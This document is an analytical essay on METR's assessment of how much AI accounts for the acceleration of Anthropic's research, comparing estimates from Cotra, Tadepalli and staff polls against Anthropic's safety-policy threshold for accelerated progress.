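Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR calls very uncertain. If progress is 1.9x as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7x as fast. The 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

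METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept increasing its training compute, but growth at a steady rate adds the same amount of progress every year. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR didn't find that it had. This weakens Todd's suggestion of an unusually large increase in compute.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This argument works well for a breakthrough, which improves models once, but is weaker for hiring, because people who joined in 2025 still work there and their effect fades only as fast as new ideas get harder to find.

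Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it.

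METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, more experiment compute could make research faster.

### From doubled progress back to researchers

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

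Cotra first converts overall progress into compute multipliers. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81x a year instead of 9x. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27x, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress, which is Greenblatt's figure, they only have to advance 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2x to 3x because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

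Next she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. With no extra compute, the labor uplift must then be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or 4x to 9x for a speedup of 2x to 3x. A speedup of 2.5x requires an uplift of 6.3x, a little above Greenblatt's threshold of 5.3x. If labor's exponent is one third, the same speedup requires 16x. Kwa's threshold of 3.5x is lower mainly because Kwa leaves out Cotra's first step.

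Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Ordinary growth in staff and chips is only enough to sustain the old pace of progress, so AI has to provide all the extra help needed to sustain the faster pace, and its contribution must keep rising. She guesses that the necessary uplift is now about 10x, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

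This step can make an enormous difference. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency triples, it takes three times the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. This is consistent with the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year. With Cotra's equal exponents, the necessary labor uplift is:

| Speed of algorithmic progress | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
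|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 6.9x | 12x |
| 2.5x | 6.3x | 14x | 32x |
| 3x | 9x | 27x | 81x |

An uplift of 81x is hard to believe at a company whose staff say AI mostly assists them. Either the speedup is at the low end, or the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than the 81x figure assumes, or more compute accounts for part of the speedup. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found that the labor needed for a 1% gain stopped rising in early 2025. If that were true at Anthropic, the uplifts in the first column would be enough to sustain the new pace.

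Cotra's 10x figure refers to roughly what Redwood Research calls serial labor acceleration. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### The staff's twelvefold estimate

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Cotra notes that the 12x is surprisingly close to her own figure of 10x.

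The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. The overall speedup implied by the 12x figure also depends on how much compute is assumed to matter. In Greenblatt's model, 12x would make overall progress 2.9x as fast, near the top of METR's range. If the exponent on labor is one third instead of 0.55, the result is 1.9x.

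Faster coding alone is unlikely to produce an uplift of 10x or 12x. A tenfold uplift would require 100 times the code by Kwa's simplest formula, but Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much in the second quarter. If Cotra's figure is right, most of the gain must come from AI helping with the rest of the job, such as analyzing results and deciding what to try next.

Some staff comments to METR support this reading. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post about the assessment. Speeding up coding further would help that researcher very little. Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, but testing ten ideas at once also uses more compute.

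### How much of the credit belongs to compute

The most detailed objection to the 80% is based on that extra compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments, which is also part of R&D compute.

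Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, applied to R&D compute as a whole. In this formula the value of an extra unit of compute is proportional to

(labor / R&D compute)^0.55

When AI multiplies labor by K, each unit of compute becomes more valuable. If its price stays the same, the lab should keep buying until the ratio returns to its old level, by which point R&D compute has also grown K-fold. Research then speeds up by

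K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

Tadepalli's argument also changes Cotra's. If compute grew along with labor, algorithmic progress that is 2.5x as fast would need a labor uplift of only 2.5x at the start, not 6.3x. The 2.5x figure matches Kwa's estimate from July and would make the staff's 12x far too high.

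METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra compute for experiments, so AI is in a sense responsible for the whole 80%. But with the same AI and no extra compute, a K of 2.5 would make Anthropic's algorithmic progress only 1.7x as fast. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for judging what more labor achieves by itself.

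### Testing the 44%

The most doubtful assumption is that the price of compute stays the same however much Anthropic uses. A lab that wants more compute for research has to buy chips in a tight market or divert chips that serve paying customers.

If the price rises, the lab buys less and AI gets more of the credit. The table uses Tadepalli's exponents and a labor uplift of 4x.

| Rise in the cost of an extra unit each time R&D compute doubles | Growth in R&D compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
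|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4x | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 57% | 23% |
| 2x | 1.6x | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 64% | 16% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes that a constant price is probably unrealistic, and calculates that AI gets 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost rises about 2.5x with each doubling. That matches the last row. Google reportedly pays about twice the spot rate for large clusters, so a steep rise is plausible.

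The exponents are easier to defend. If labor's exponent were 0.9, AI's share would be 72% even at a constant price. The NanoGPT speedrun implies an exponent of about that size, but a test there costs 40 cents. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI's estimates that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a much lower exponent. Anthropic's accounts suggest 0.22 to 0.53, which would make AI's share only 18% to 42%. The comment about being limited by ideas and compute hints that labor and compute are complements. If they are, AI gets less than 75% of the credit it shares with compute, even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

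Another objection is that Anthropic couldn't move compute fast enough. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could hardly have ordered chips in 2024 for a labor uplift that arrived in 2026. Tadepalli replies that labs constantly reconsider how to divide their compute. AI would get 80% of the shared credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. A lab can move chips between teams in a week, as OpenAI did in August, but moving them from customers to researchers reduces revenue.

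Anthropic's spending gives a rough check. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023. If half to all of that went to R&D, its spending on R&D compute grew 2.7x to 4x a year until early 2025. That spending then rose from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or at least 4.9x. R&D compute therefore grew roughly 1.2x to 1.9x as much as it would have on the earlier trend.

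With an exponent of 0.45, the extra compute makes algorithmic progress 1.1x to 1.3x as fast. That is 11% to 30% of a 2.5x speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is less than Tadepalli's 36% but too much to ignore. The check measures compute in dollars instead of chips and includes final training runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude. It stops in June, before Anthropic finished training Models 2 to 4.

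AI's share of the acceleration is therefore probably between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%. On the 1.9x measure, this means AI alone made progress 1.4x to 1.7x as fast. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its experiment compute grew before and after October 2025, without revealing any of its methods.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It later warned investors in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

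She relies on the version of the safety policy that took effect in July. As she describes it, the doubling must be plausibly due to AI and is measured against the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate is a doubling mostly due to AI, which seems to meet that test.

Whether progress has met the policy's threshold is a closer call than that. If only AI's own contribution counts, as it did in the Mythos Preview system card, progress is 1.8x as fast if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, and 1.4x as fast if it accounts for Tadepalli's 44%. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If part of that period was unusually slow, the threshold is higher than twice METR's baseline.

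Anthropic didn't dispute METR's main findings. Sam McCandlish, the cofounder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

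That argument is reasonable for hiding methods but weaker for hiding totals, such as the growth in experiment compute. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the threshold.

Later AECI scores may be harder to interpret. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The delay could slow the index's growth for a while, even if AI is helping researchers as much as before.

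Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule creates a small natural experiment, because teams will use the old model for two weeks and then switch to the new one while their staff and chips stay nearly the same. Two weeks is too short to detect a change in the AECI, but Anthropic could compare how many experiments teams finish and how many of their ideas succeed before and after the switch. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the company follows the rule.
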